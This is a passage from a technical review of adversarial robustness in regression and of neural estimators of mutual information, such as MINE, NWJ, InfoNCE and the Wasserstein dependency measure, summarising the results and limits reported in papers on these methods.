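The labels for VAT and another method, a variational autoencoder, seem to be swapped between the main results and the appendix. If the appendix is right, VAT was 21% and 41% worse instead, which is still poor. A bigger problem is that the baseline has a Gaussian process on top and VAT does not. Without a run of the same network with the penalty switched off, we can't tell whether the penalty did harm or the plain network was already weak with so few labels, only that adding VAT was not enough to match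 the baseline.

The linear case suggests that the unlabelled data might not help in regression because they only add places where the function should be flat, whereas in classification they help VAT place the boundary. Jean and colleagues make a similar point, that many semi-supervised methods assume decision boundaries lie where data are sparse. Their own method reduces the predictive variance of the Gaussian process at unlabelled inputs, and lowered the median error by 4.2% with 100 labels and 5.8% with 300.

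### What counts as an attack on a regression model

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the predicted class changes and the correct class does not. In regression, almost any perturbation changes the prediction a little, so researchers have to decide how much change counts as a failure. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, defined the adversary's objective as the squared error between the prediction and the observed output, with the perturbed input restricted to a small box around the original. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) still found no formal definition of an adversarial attack on regression in the literature and followed Nguyen and Raff's approach.

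This definition assumes the correct output stays the same when the input changes. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge this is not strictly true. If house prices rise with floor area, a slightly larger house should have a slightly higher price. Suppose the true function is linear with weights $(3,4)$ and a model has learned it perfectly. A perturbation of length 0.1 can move the prediction by 0.5. Under the definition, this change is an error, even though the new prediction is correct for the new input. Pang and colleagues raised the same objection for class probabilities, but in regression it applies to practically every input.

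#### A penalty that allows some change

Nguyen and Raff penalized only changes in the prediction that are larger than expected. For each training input, their algorithm finds the nearest other training input and uses the difference between their labels as the allowed change. It then draws 100 random perturbations from a region whose size depends on the distance to that neighbour, and penalizes the squared change in the prediction whenever the change exceeds the allowed amount.

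They tested this on six targets, using networks with one hidden layer and a ten-step attack that could change each normalized input by up to 0.1. They compared it with ordinary training and with a gradient penalty, which penalizes any sensitivity of the loss to the input. The table gives the mean squared error on clean inputs and then under attack.

| Target | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Penalty with allowance |
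|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Boston | 14.7 / 48.9 | 13.2 / 37.3 | 14.8 / 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 / 2,010 | 1,760 / 1,910 | 252 / 287 |
| Position of CT scan slices | 94 / 522 | 102 / 376 | 145 / 321 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 / 0.322 | 0.072 / 0.157 | 0.062 / 0.251 |
| Decay of a ship's compressor | 0.00034 / 0.0173 | 0.00036 / 0.0142 | 0.00031 / 0.0118 |
| Decay of a ship's turbine | 0.00014 / 0.0132 | 0.00015 / 0.0133 | 0.00016 / 0.0127 |

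The penalty with an allowance had the lowest error under attack on five of the six targets, but the strength of the evidence varies by target. On the murder data, the clean error fell by a factor of seven, so most of the improvement is unrelated to attacks. Ordinary training had fitted the data badly, and replacing squared error with a loss less sensitive to outliers also fixed most of the problem. On the turbine data, the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit is clearest for the house prices, where the error under attack nearly halved without an increase in clean error. For the CT scans, the clean error rose by about half.

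These results also don't isolate the effect of the allowance. The gradient penalty has no allowance, but it also uses gradients instead of random perturbations and applies the same strength everywhere. A fairer test would keep the random perturbations and set the allowance to zero. The allowance is also a rough estimate. If the labels are noisy, two neighbours can have very different labels by chance, and the penalty then permits large changes that the true function does not make.

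#### How much robustness is possible

*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* compares several definitions of error under attack. The main one is the distance between the prediction at the perturbed input and the true function at the original input. A TRADES-style objective with squared loss, which adds the ordinary squared error to the largest squared change in the prediction, is nearly equivalent. If the noise variance is subtracted from this objective, the squared error under attack is between 0.2 and 2 times the result. A method that makes either quantity small therefore makes the other small, which gives some support to the squared-difference penalty in SMART.

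The paper then asks how small this error can be for the best possible method on the hardest function in a class. Suppose the true function has smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the input has $d$ dimensions, and the adversary can move it by a distance $r$. With $n$ training examples, the squared error under attack is of the order

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

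The term with $n$ is the usual error from limited data. The term with $r$ comes from the true function, which can change by an amount proportional to $r$ when it has at least one derivative. Neither more data nor a different divergence reduces this term.

The attack starts to matter when the two terms are about equal. With 10,000 examples and a function that has two derivatives, this happens at $r\approx0.025$ in one dimension and $r\approx0.27$ in ten, if we ignore constant factors and scale the inputs to lie between 0 and 1. An attack of size 0.1 would therefore dominate the error in one dimension but would not change its order of magnitude in ten, where the error from limited data is already larger.

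Accuracy on average is not enough to reach this limit. A fitted function can be wrong at many isolated points without affecting its average error, because a random input almost never lands on one of them. An adversary can move inputs onto those points, even with a very small $r$. The method that the paper proves optimal avoids this by fitting one polynomial to all the data in each small region of the input space. When the attack is large enough to matter, these regions must widen in proportion to $r$.

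## Mutual information estimated from samples

The mutual information between an input and its representation usually can't be computed from a formula, unlike the divergences between two predictions, so an adversary that raises or lowers it works with an estimate. The most common way to get an estimate with usable gradients is to train a second neural network, called a critic, alongside the model.

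### How a critic bounds mutual information

Let $P$ be the joint distribution of $X$ and $Z$, and let $Q$ be the product of their marginals, so that $I(X;Z)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$. Pairs from the dataset are samples from $P$. Shuffling the dataset so that each $x$ is paired with the $z$ of another example gives samples from $Q$. The critic $T(x,z)$ assigns each pair a score, ideally high for real pairs and low for shuffled ones.

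Any critic gives a lower bound on the mutual information. To see why, use its scores to reweight $Q$ into a new distribution $R=Q\,e^{T}/\mathbb E_Q[e^{T}]$. The log-ratio of $P$ to $Q$ is the log-ratio of $P$ to $R$ plus that of $R$ to $Q$, and averaging over $P$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|R)+\mathbb E_P[T]-\log\mathbb E_Q[e^{T}].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the first term on the right leaves the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

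$$I(X;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_P[T]-\log\mathbb E_Q[e^{T}].$$

The two sides are equal when $R=P$, which happens when $T$ is the log-ratio of $P$ to $Q$ plus any constant. Mutual information can then be estimated by training the critic with gradient ascent until the bound stops rising. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues introduced this method as MINE in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018).

For the two fair coins that agree 90% of the time, the log-ratio is $\log 1.8=0.588$ for a pair that agrees and $\log 0.2=-1.609$ for a pair that doesn't. A critic with these scores averages $0.9\times0.588-0.1\times1.609=0.37$ over real pairs, and the second term of the bound is $\log 1=0$. The bound therefore equals the true value of 0.37 nats. A critic that scores every pair the same gives a bound of zero.

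#### MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE

In practice MINE replaces $\mathbb E_Q[e^T]$ with an average over one small batch, and the logarithm of that average is biased, as it was for the Bayesian models of Arce and colleagues. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias in the gradient with a moving average over recent batches. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) showed that the corrected gradients are unbiased gradients of a slightly different lower bound. But MINE's estimate is, on average, higher than the true value of its bound for the critic it uses, so the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information.

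The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm. Since $\log u\le u/e$ for every positive $u$,

$$I(X;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_P[T]-\mathbb E_Q[e^{T-1}].$$

This expression contains only plain averages, so its estimates and gradients are unbiased for a given critic. However, adding a constant to the scores now changes the bound. In the coin example, the critic above gives an NWJ bound of almost zero, and the bound reaches 0.37 only after we add 1 to every score.

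InfoNCE compares each real pair with the other pairings in a batch of $n$ examples:

$$I(X;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{e^{T(x_i,z_i)}}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{T(x_i,z_j)}}\right].$$

The numerator also appears in the sum in the denominator, so the fraction is at most $n$ and the estimate is at most $\log n$. This keeps the variance low, but with 128 examples the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed 4.85 nats. InfoNCE also scores $n^2$ pairs, or 16,384 for a batch of 128. Poole and colleagues constructed bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE, with a setting $\alpha$ that raises the limit to $\log(n/\alpha)$ but increases the variance.

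#### Variance that grows exponentially

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least

$$\frac{e^{I(X;Z)}-1}{n}.$$

The same limit holds for MINE as $n$ becomes large. With 128 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation of NWJ is at least 1.1 nats when the true mutual information is 5 nats, and at least 13 nats when it is 10. The estimate varies this much because it depends on the average of $e^T$ over shuffled pairs. Most of that average comes from rare pairs that happen to match as well as real ones, and a typical batch contains none of them. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat when the true value is 10 takes at least 22,000 shuffled pairs.

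Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips extreme values of $e^T$ before averaging. Clipping cut the variance by nearly a factor of 100 on one benchmark, with similar bias, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information.

Song and Ermon also tested the estimators on images, where the true mutual information is unknown but must obey certain rules. For example, if $X$ is an image and $Z$ is its top half, then combining two independent images, and likewise their top halves, should double the mutual information. When $Z$ instead included most of the image, the critic-based estimates barely increased after this combination. None of the estimators passed every test, and they concluded that methods which optimize these estimates may succeed for reasons that have little to do with mutual information.

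### What a finite sample can guarantee

A better critic or a different bound cannot remove this difficulty completely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that computes a lower bound from $n$ samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They proved that, for $n\ge50$, such a method returns at most

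$$2\log n+5$$

nats with probability at least 96%, however large the true mutual information is. This is 14.7 nats for 128 samples and 26.6 for 50,000.

The result for the KL divergence is tighter. If we know $P$ exactly and have $n$ samples from $Q$, a guaranteed lower bound on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ almost never exceeds $\log n$, which is 4.9 nats for 128 samples and 10.8 for 50,000.

The proof of the KL result mixes a little of $P$ into $Q$:

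$$\tilde Q=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)Q+\frac1n P.$$

$\tilde Q$ gives every outcome at least $1/n$ of its probability under $P$, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|\tilde Q)$ is at most $\log n$. A sample of size $n$ from $\tilde Q$ has at least a 25% chance of containing nothing from the $P$ part, in which case it has the same distribution as a sample from $Q$. A method that must not overestimate the divergence for $\tilde Q$ therefore has to return at most $\log n$ for $Q$ too, even if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is much larger.

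This contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper, which gave a sample size that did not grow exponentially. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the theorem's proof, which misapplied Hoeffding's inequality by treating the exponential of the critic's score as if it had the same range as the score.

#### Estimators outside the limit

The limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution, not to methods that assume, for example, Gaussian data, or that offer no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos proposed a method without a guarantee, called the difference of entropies. It trains one model to predict $X$ and another to predict $X$ from $Z$, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Each model's expected loss is an upper bound on an entropy, and a sample average estimates that loss well, but the difference between the two losses is neither an upper nor a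 lower bound on the mutual information.

The estimators were compared on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, with 128 new samples at each of 3,000 training steps. The table gives the estimates in nats.

| True value | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 18.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 106.3 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 4.9 | 104.2 |

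The critics look better here than they would in practice, because McAllester and Stratos used the true values to tune every estimator. The difference of entropies also had an advantage in this column, since its models were Gaussian like the data. It did almost as well with a logistic distribution, which did not match the data.

#### The 2026 benchmark

Later estimators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. One network learns the gradient of the log-density of a noisy $X$ with respect to $X$, both with and without $Z$ as an input. Summing the average squared difference between the two gradients over all noise levels gives the mutual information. This method avoids averaging $e^T$ but requires training a diffusion model.

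*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared these estimators with critics and with older methods based on distances between neighbouring points. No estimator was best in every setting. The neighbour-based methods beat the critics on low-dimensional data while using much less computation, but were impractical on raw images. The diffusion estimators did best when both the dimension and the mutual information were high, but they needed the most samples and tended to overestimate the mutual information when they had too few.

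The diffusion estimators avoid the $\log n$ limit, but they can still underestimate mutual information. With 64-dimensional Gaussian data, 100,000 samples and a true value of 128 nats, the better diffusion estimator gave about 100 nats. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each variable to be uniform, which does not change the mutual information, the estimate fell to about 50. In low dimensions, every estimator levelled off at high mutual information.

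They also paired MNIST images that shared either a digit label, which resembles classification, or a brightness level, which resembles regression. The table gives the average error in nats.

| Shared variable | True value | MINE | NWJ | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit label | 2.0 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Brightness | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Brightness | 3.0 | 0.63 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Brightness | 5.0 | 2.30 | 3.49 | 0.93 |

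At 2 nats, the estimators did no worse on the continuous variable than on the label. Regression is difficult because the mutual information can exceed 2.3 nats, the maximum for ten classes, and at 5 nats MINE was off by almost half the true value.

#### Data with few underlying dimensions

Mutual information is harder to estimate when it is large or when it comes from many weak dependencies. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors from 10 hidden variables on each side, with 2.8 nats of mutual information. Their procedure recovered this value from only 256 samples. This is consistent with the limit above, since 2.8 nats is well below $\log 256\approx5.5$.

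With 100 hidden variables and the same total information, the estimate was still too low after about 100,000 samples. With 500 it was far too low, because each hidden variable carried only about 0.006 nats, too little to distinguish from chance. The number of samples needed therefore depends mainly on how many hidden variables the two sides share, and much less on how many numbers describe each side.

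The procedure must also keep the critic from memorizing its training pairs. Abdelaleem and colleagues track the estimate on separate test pairs, stop training where it peaks, and report the training estimate from that point. They repeat the calculation on smaller subsets of the data to detect any remaining bias. These checks would be hard for an adversary to use because each perturbation changes the distribution the critic has to learn.

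Compressing the data first can help in a similar way. Foresti and colleagues found that MINE failed on raw CIFAR-10 images but was off by at most 0.02 nats after an image network had reduced each image to 16 numbers. But the compression must keep the relevant information, so an adversary could also attack the compressing network.

### Why a lower bound is unsafe to minimize

A model can safely maximize a lower bound on mutual information, because if the exact bound reaches 3 nats, the mutual information is at least 3 nats. But when an adversary minimizes the bound, a low value may only mean that the critic no longer fits the data.

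Suppose the two coins are an input and its representation, and the critic has learned that they agree 90% of the time. A perturbation now reverses the representation, so they disagree 90% of the time. The mutual information is still 0.37 nats, because each coin predicts the other as well as before. But the old critic's average score on real pairs is now

$$0.1\times0.588-0.9\times1.609=-1.39.$$

The bound has dropped by 1.76 nats although the perturbation removed no information. The adversary has exploited an error in the critic, so training the model on this perturbation teaches it to correct the wrong problem.

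Retraining the critic would restore the bound to 0.37 nats in this example. In a real training loop, retraining adds computation to every step, and even a well-trained critic can miss information stored in some forms. When the true mutual information is infinite, as it is for most deterministic networks with continuous inputs, the adversary can lower the estimate by hiding information from the critic rather than removing it.

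When the mutual information is high, the InfoNCE critic may be able to tell every real pair in a batch of size $n$ from the shuffled ones. The estimate then stays close to $\log n$ and its gradient is close to zero, so the adversary gets little guidance about which direction to search.

An upper bound is safe to minimize. Poole and colleagues describe one for a representation with known random noise, so that we can compute the distribution $p(z|x)$ of the representation for each input:

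$$I(X;Z)\;\le\;\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\Big].$$

Any distribution $q$ gives a valid bound, and no critic is needed. For example, suppose that for each input $Z$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and that its mean follows a standard Gaussian over the dataset. A standard Gaussian $q$ then gives a bound of 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.35. The closer $q$ is to the overall distribution of $Z$, the tighter the bound. If the representation has no noise, the bound is infinite for continuous data.

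### Worst-case mutual information for representations

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, used a critic to train representations without labels. An encoder $g$ learns to keep as much information as possible about its input, while an adversary moves the inputs to make it keep less:

$$\max_g\;\min_{X'}\;I\big(X';g(X')\big).$$

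The adversary can move each image by at most $\varepsilon$, as in ordinary adversarial training. This minimum matters because a classifier can only use the information that the representation contains. Fano's inequality turns this into a bound. With $K$ equally common classes, the error under attack of any classifier that uses the representation is at least

$$1-\frac{\min_{X'}I(X';g(X'))+\log2}{\log K}.$$

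For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the bound does not limit accuracy under attack once the worst-case information exceeds 1.61 nats. The highest estimate that Zhu and colleagues found, 1.08 nats for the outputs of an adversarially trained network, limits that accuracy to 77%. The robust networks reached about 50%.

However, the 77% limit is unreliable because Fano's inequality requires the true information or an upper bound on it, and a critic tends to underestimate it. For a deterministic encoder that gives 10,000 images different outputs, the true information is 9.2 nats, and the inequality gives no limit. The estimates still have some use as a diagnostic, since CIFAR-10 networks whose estimates fell more under attack also tended to lose more accuracy.

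#### What the training loop computes

The objective requires three searches at once. The critic adjusts its weights to raise the estimate, the adversary changes the images to lower it, and the encoder adjusts its weights to raise it. If the adversary takes $S$ steps on a batch of $B$ images, each update needs $B\times S$ more forward and backward passes than estimating ordinary mutual information. For example, a 10-step search on 128 images adds 1,280 passes to the computation needed to train the critic.

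Minimizing a lower bound is less harmful here than in general, because the encoder then maximizes the result. If the averages and the search are exact, the bound's minimum over all perturbations never exceeds the true worst-case mutual information, so the encoder is still maximizing a valid lower bound. However, the perturbations may lower the bound through weaknesses in the critic rather than in the encoder.

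#### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues trained encoders on unlabelled images, then used labels to train small classifiers on the encoders' representations. They compared their method with an existing one that maximizes estimated mutual information on clean images. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The table gives averages over four runs for a two-layer classifier.

| Encoder | Classifier training | Clean images | Under attack |
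|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mutual information | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Clean mutual information | Adversarial | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Worst-case mutual information | Ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Worst-case mutual information | Adversarial | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Trained with labels | Ordinary | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| Trained with labels | Adversarial | 70.7% | 40.5% |

With adversarial training of the classifier, the worst-case encoder raised accuracy under attack from 15.1% to 31.5% and also did much better on clean images. These gains are reliable, since the standard deviations were at most 1.5 points. Training everything with labels worked even better.

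The comparison shows that training the encoder on perturbed images helped, but not that the gains came from mutual information. Testing that would require a comparison with a simpler method that needs no critic, in which the adversary pushes each representation as far as possible from its clean value and the encoder learns to resist that change.

### MINE as a measure of similarity

Mutual information can also constrain the similarity between a perturbed input and the original. *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies this constraint to autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder outputs pixel values instead of class probabilities, so the task resembles regression in this respect.

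Their adversary looks for an input that is very different from the original but that the autoencoder still maps close to it. For an autoencoder $\Phi$, it solves

$$\min_\delta\; I(x;\,x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-\Phi(x+\delta)\|\le\|x-\Phi(x)\|.$$

The resulting images go into the training set along with the originals. This reverses the usual setup, in which an adversarial perturbation is small and raises the loss.

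A single image and its perturbed copy are not random variables, so Hsu and colleagues created a sample by passing both through the network's first convolutional layer, which produces a set of filtered versions of each image called feature maps. MINE then pairs each original map with its perturbed counterpart, and shuffles the maps to get mismatched pairs.

The search takes 40 steps per image by default, and each step includes a MINE estimate, so the 60,000 training images of MNIST require 2.4 million estimates. This is more manageable than in a full training loop, because the algorithm creates the images once and then retrains the autoencoder from scratch.

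#### Values that cannot be mutual information

Hsu and colleagues also reversed the objective for classifiers, searching for misclassified images whose estimated mutual information with the original was highest. On CIFAR-10, the estimate averaged 17.1 nats. It was computed from 96 feature maps, but the mutual information for 96 equally likely pairs is at most $\log 96 \approx 4.6$ nats.

An overfitted critic can inflate MINE's estimate of mutual information. If the critic scores all 96 real pairs 17 and all the shuffled pairs 0, MINE returns 17. If it scores the real pairs 50 instead, MINE returns 50. The adversary also tries to raise this estimate, so it favours perturbations on which the critic overestimates. The results are better understood as a learned similarity score than as an amount of information.

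#### Gains over random noise

The similarity score may still be useful for creating training data. The table compares it with the better of two levels of random Gaussian noise on four autoencoders. The values are test reconstruction errors multiplied by 1,000.

| Data | Autoencoder | No added data | MINE adversary | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sparse | 5.61 | 2.43 | 2.80 |
| MNIST | Dense | 2.58 | 2.28 | 2.38 |
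| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.01 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 47.9 | 45.8 | 55.4 |
| SVHN | Sparse | 8.87 | 2.35 | 2.93 |
| SVHN | Dense | 6.59 | 4.21 | 8.58 |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

The MINE adversary had the lowest error in all eight cases, but the size of its advantage varies a lot. Its largest improvement was 73.5%, for the sparse autoencoder on SVHN, where random noise achieved 67%, a difference within the variation between runs. The methods are almost equal in the last two rows. The advantage is clearest for the dense autoencoder on SVHN, where noise increased the error.

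Hsu and colleagues also tested an adversary that replaced the MINE estimate with the reconstruction error, which it tried to maximize. That version did worse than MINE in every case, but its goal conflicted with the constraint, which kept the same error low. Using the ordinary distance between the original and perturbed images would better test whether MINE is necessary.

With SimCLR, which learns image representations without labels, the extra images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.3% to 92.9%. They failed on Coil-20, a small set of object photographs, where the search found a valid perturbation for only 9% of training images and the reconstruction error nearly doubled.

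In the InfoAT results, softmax entropy worked slightly better than a neural estimate of mutual information, which is another reason to doubt that a critic is worth training.

### Information about the target

An adversary can instead minimize the information that a perturbed input $X'$ contains about the target $Y$. This information limits how well any model can predict $Y$ from $X'$, so if the adversary succeeds, even the best possible model will predict poorly.

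When the distribution is known, this problem can have an exact solution. Suppose the input is a standard Gaussian number, the target is that same number, and the average squared change may be at most $D$, with $D\le1$. Rate-distortion theory, the study of how much information survives lossy compression, gives the least information that $X'$ can keep:

$$\tfrac12\log\frac1D.$$

The adversary's optimal attack multiplies the input by $1-D$ and adds Gaussian noise with variance $D(1-D)$. For $D=0.5$, this leaves 0.35 nats of mutual information, and the best possible model has a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding independent noise of the same size, with variance 0.5, is considerably weaker. It leaves 0.55 nats and an error of 0.33.

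Predictions are poor when the images contain little information about the labels, but an existing model can also predict poorly when they contain a lot. If an attack could turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the images would contain just as much information about the labels, but a classifier trained on the original images would get every answer wrong.

With real data, the joint distribution is unknown, but the model itself can take the place of the critic. If it predicts a distribution $q(y|x')$, a bound that Poole and colleagues trace to Barber and Agakov gives

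$$I(X';Y)\;\ge\;H(Y)+\mathbb E\big[\log q(Y|X')\big].$$

For numerical targets, differential entropy replaces $H(Y)$. The adversary cannot change the targets, so their entropy is constant, and minimizing the right-hand side is the same as maximizing the negative log-likelihood. The negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss for a classifier, and squared error plus a constant for a Gaussian output with fixed variance.

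Standard adversarial training can therefore be seen as a search for a model that keeps this lower bound high under attack. The adversary still minimizes a lower bound, so it may exploit the model's errors without removing information about the target. This is useful here because training needs to correct those errors. Adversarial training also avoids the hardest estimation problem, since predicting a label or a number from an image is much easier than measuring all the information a representation contains about the image.

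## Dependence measures that restrict the function class

Mutual information is hard to estimate because its definition puts no limit on the critic. A relation between two variables counts in full even if only a rapidly oscillating function could detect it, and no finite sample can rule out every such relation. Two newer measures restrict the functions allowed. The Wasserstein dependency measure limits how steeply the critic's score can change, and usable information, or V-information, counts only what a chosen family of models can predict.

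### Weaker critics and better representations

Limiting the critic can improve the learned representation even when the estimate of mutual information gets worse. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves. They trained an encoder for each half to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information between the two representations, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the top half's representation. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of the top half reached about 85% accuracy.

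They tried three critics with the NWJ bound. A neural network that took both representations as input gave the highest and therefore tightest bound, but accuracy with its encoders was barely higher than with raw pixels. The simplest critic, which multiplies the two representations through a single matrix, gave a looser bound and the best accuracy. These results are averages over 20 runs on one simple dataset.

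Another experiment used invertible encoders, which lose no information, so the true mutual information is the same for any weights. The estimate and the accuracy still rose during training. Tschannen and colleagues also trained an invertible encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible. Classification from its outputs was much less accurate than from raw pixels, although the mutual information was at its maximum. The limits on the critic and the encoder therefore explain the good representations better than mutual information does.

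### The Wasserstein dependency measure

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replaced the KL divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance:

$$I_W(X;Y)=W_1\big(p(x,y),\;p(x)p(y)\big).$$

This is the least average distance that probability must travel to make $X$ and $Y$ independent. An equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual, uses a critic $T$:

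$$I_W(X;Y)=\sup_{T\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb E_P[T]-\mathbb E_Q[T].$$

As before, $P$ is the distribution of real pairs and $Q$ is the distribution of shuffled pairs. A critic is 1-Lipschitz if its scores for two pairs never differ by more than the distance between the pairs. The formula has no exponential, so a few rare shuffled pairs cannot dominate the average as they do in the NWJ estimate.

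For the two fair coins that agree 90% of the time, label the sides 0 and 1, and let the distance between two pairs be the sum of the differences on each coin. The best critic equals ½ when the coins agree and −½ when they don't, which gives $0.9\times\tfrac12-0.1\times\tfrac12=0.4$.

#### A finite value when y = x

Suppose $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $Y=X$. The mutual information is infinite, but $I_W$ is finite. Moving a shuffled pair $(x,y)$ to $(x,x)$ puts it on the diagonal, where all the real pairs lie. The distance moved is $|x-y|$, and no point on the diagonal is closer. Two independent uniform numbers differ by ⅓ on average, so $I_W=\tfrac13$. The critic $T=-|x-y|$ gives the same value.

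Nies, Staudt and Munk (2021) proved a general version in *Transport Dependency*. If the distance between two $(X, Y)$ pairs is the sum of the distances on $X$ and $Y$, $I_W$ never exceeds the average distance between two independent draws of $Y$, and it reaches that value exactly when $Y$ is a 1-Lipschitz function of $X$. They also showed that adding independent noise of average size 0.01 to $Y$ can lower $I_W$ by at most 0.02. Uniform noise of that size reduces the mutual information in this example from infinity to about 3.2 nats.

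For two Gaussian variables with standard deviation 1, both measures have a closed form if the transport cost is the squared distance:

| Correlation | Mutual information | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 4.26 | 1.15 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.17 |

$I_W$ also gives less weight to relations that oscillate. If $Y$ is a zigzag function of $X$ with eight straight segments, the mutual information is still infinite, but $I_W$ is at most 1/24, because a short horizontal shift moves a shuffled pair onto the zigzag. Nies and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to tell such a relation from noise with limited data.

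Other measures, such as Chatterjee's rank correlation, reach their maximum whenever $Y$ is any function of $X$, however irregular. Ansari and Wiesel (2026), in *Dependence Measures via Adapted Optimal Transport*, explain why this makes estimation harder. When inputs are continuous, no value of $x$ repeats, so $Y$ is always a function of $X$ in the sample, and a direct calculation gives the maximum even if the variables are independent. They instead group the data into bins, and prove that for one-dimensional variables the error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/3}$ under a smoothness condition. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data.

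#### The objective used in practice

Ozair and colleagues used the InfoNCE objective with only 1-Lipschitz critics, rather than maximizing the dual formula directly. They call this Wasserstein predictive coding. They kept InfoNCE's logarithm of summed exponentials because it makes the gradients less noisy. The objective is a lower bound on both $I_W$ and the mutual information, and like InfoNCE it cannot exceed $\log n$.

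The units determine whether the Lipschitz limit has any effect. In the coin example with a very large batch, the objective is 0.28, below both $I_W$ (0.40) and the mutual information (0.37). If we label the sides 0 and 10 instead, $I_W$ rises to 4 but the objective rises only to 0.37. The best InfoNCE critic already satisfies the limit in those units, so the method is the same as ordinary InfoNCE.

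#### Experiments with a known amount of information

Ozair and colleagues built image pairs whose mutual information they could control. One image contained handwritten characters from several alphabets, and the other contained the character that follows each one in its alphabet. Each added character increased the mutual information by the logarithm of its alphabet's size. After training the encoders on 50,000 pairs, they tested whether linear classifiers could identify the characters from the representations.

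InfoNCE was nearly perfect with one or two characters, where the exponential of the mutual information is 55 and 2,860 respectively, well below the number of training pairs. With three characters, the exponential rises to 137,280, and InfoNCE's accuracy dropped sharply. Wasserstein predictive coding lost accuracy more gradually as characters were added. With nine characters, where the mutual information is 34.4 nats, both methods were far from perfect, but Wasserstein predictive coding was clearly better.

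The advantage was smaller on photographs. Networks learned to match the left and right halves of celebrities' faces, and linear classifiers then predicted attributes of the face. Wasserstein predictive coding scored 0.87 with both fully connected and convolutional networks, while InfoNCE scored 0.85 with fully connected networks and 0.82 with convolutional ones.

The two methods differ only in the Lipschitz limit, so these results show that limiting the critic's slope helped. The Wasserstein distance itself may not be the reason, since another way of smoothing the critic might have worked as well. The Wasserstein version did best with batches of 32 pairs, for which its objective cannot exceed 3.5 nats. As in the experiments of Tschannen and colleagues, a useful representation did not require an accurate estimate of the mutual information.

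#### A challenge from reinforcement learning

The measure has since become common in reinforcement learning. *METRA* (2023) teaches an agent varied skills by maximizing $I_W$ between the skills and the states they lead to, and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on this approach.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information largely explains METRA's success. In theory, METRA limits how far the representation can move in each step the agent takes, but in practice its algorithm limits only the average squared movement. With a limit of 1, one step could move the representation by 10 if the other 99 didn't move it at all, because the average squared movement would still be 1. Zheng and colleagues showed that this looser objective approximates a lower bound on mutual information similar to InfoNCE. Their own method, which maximizes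 such a bound directly, performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks.

### The costs of a Lipschitz critic

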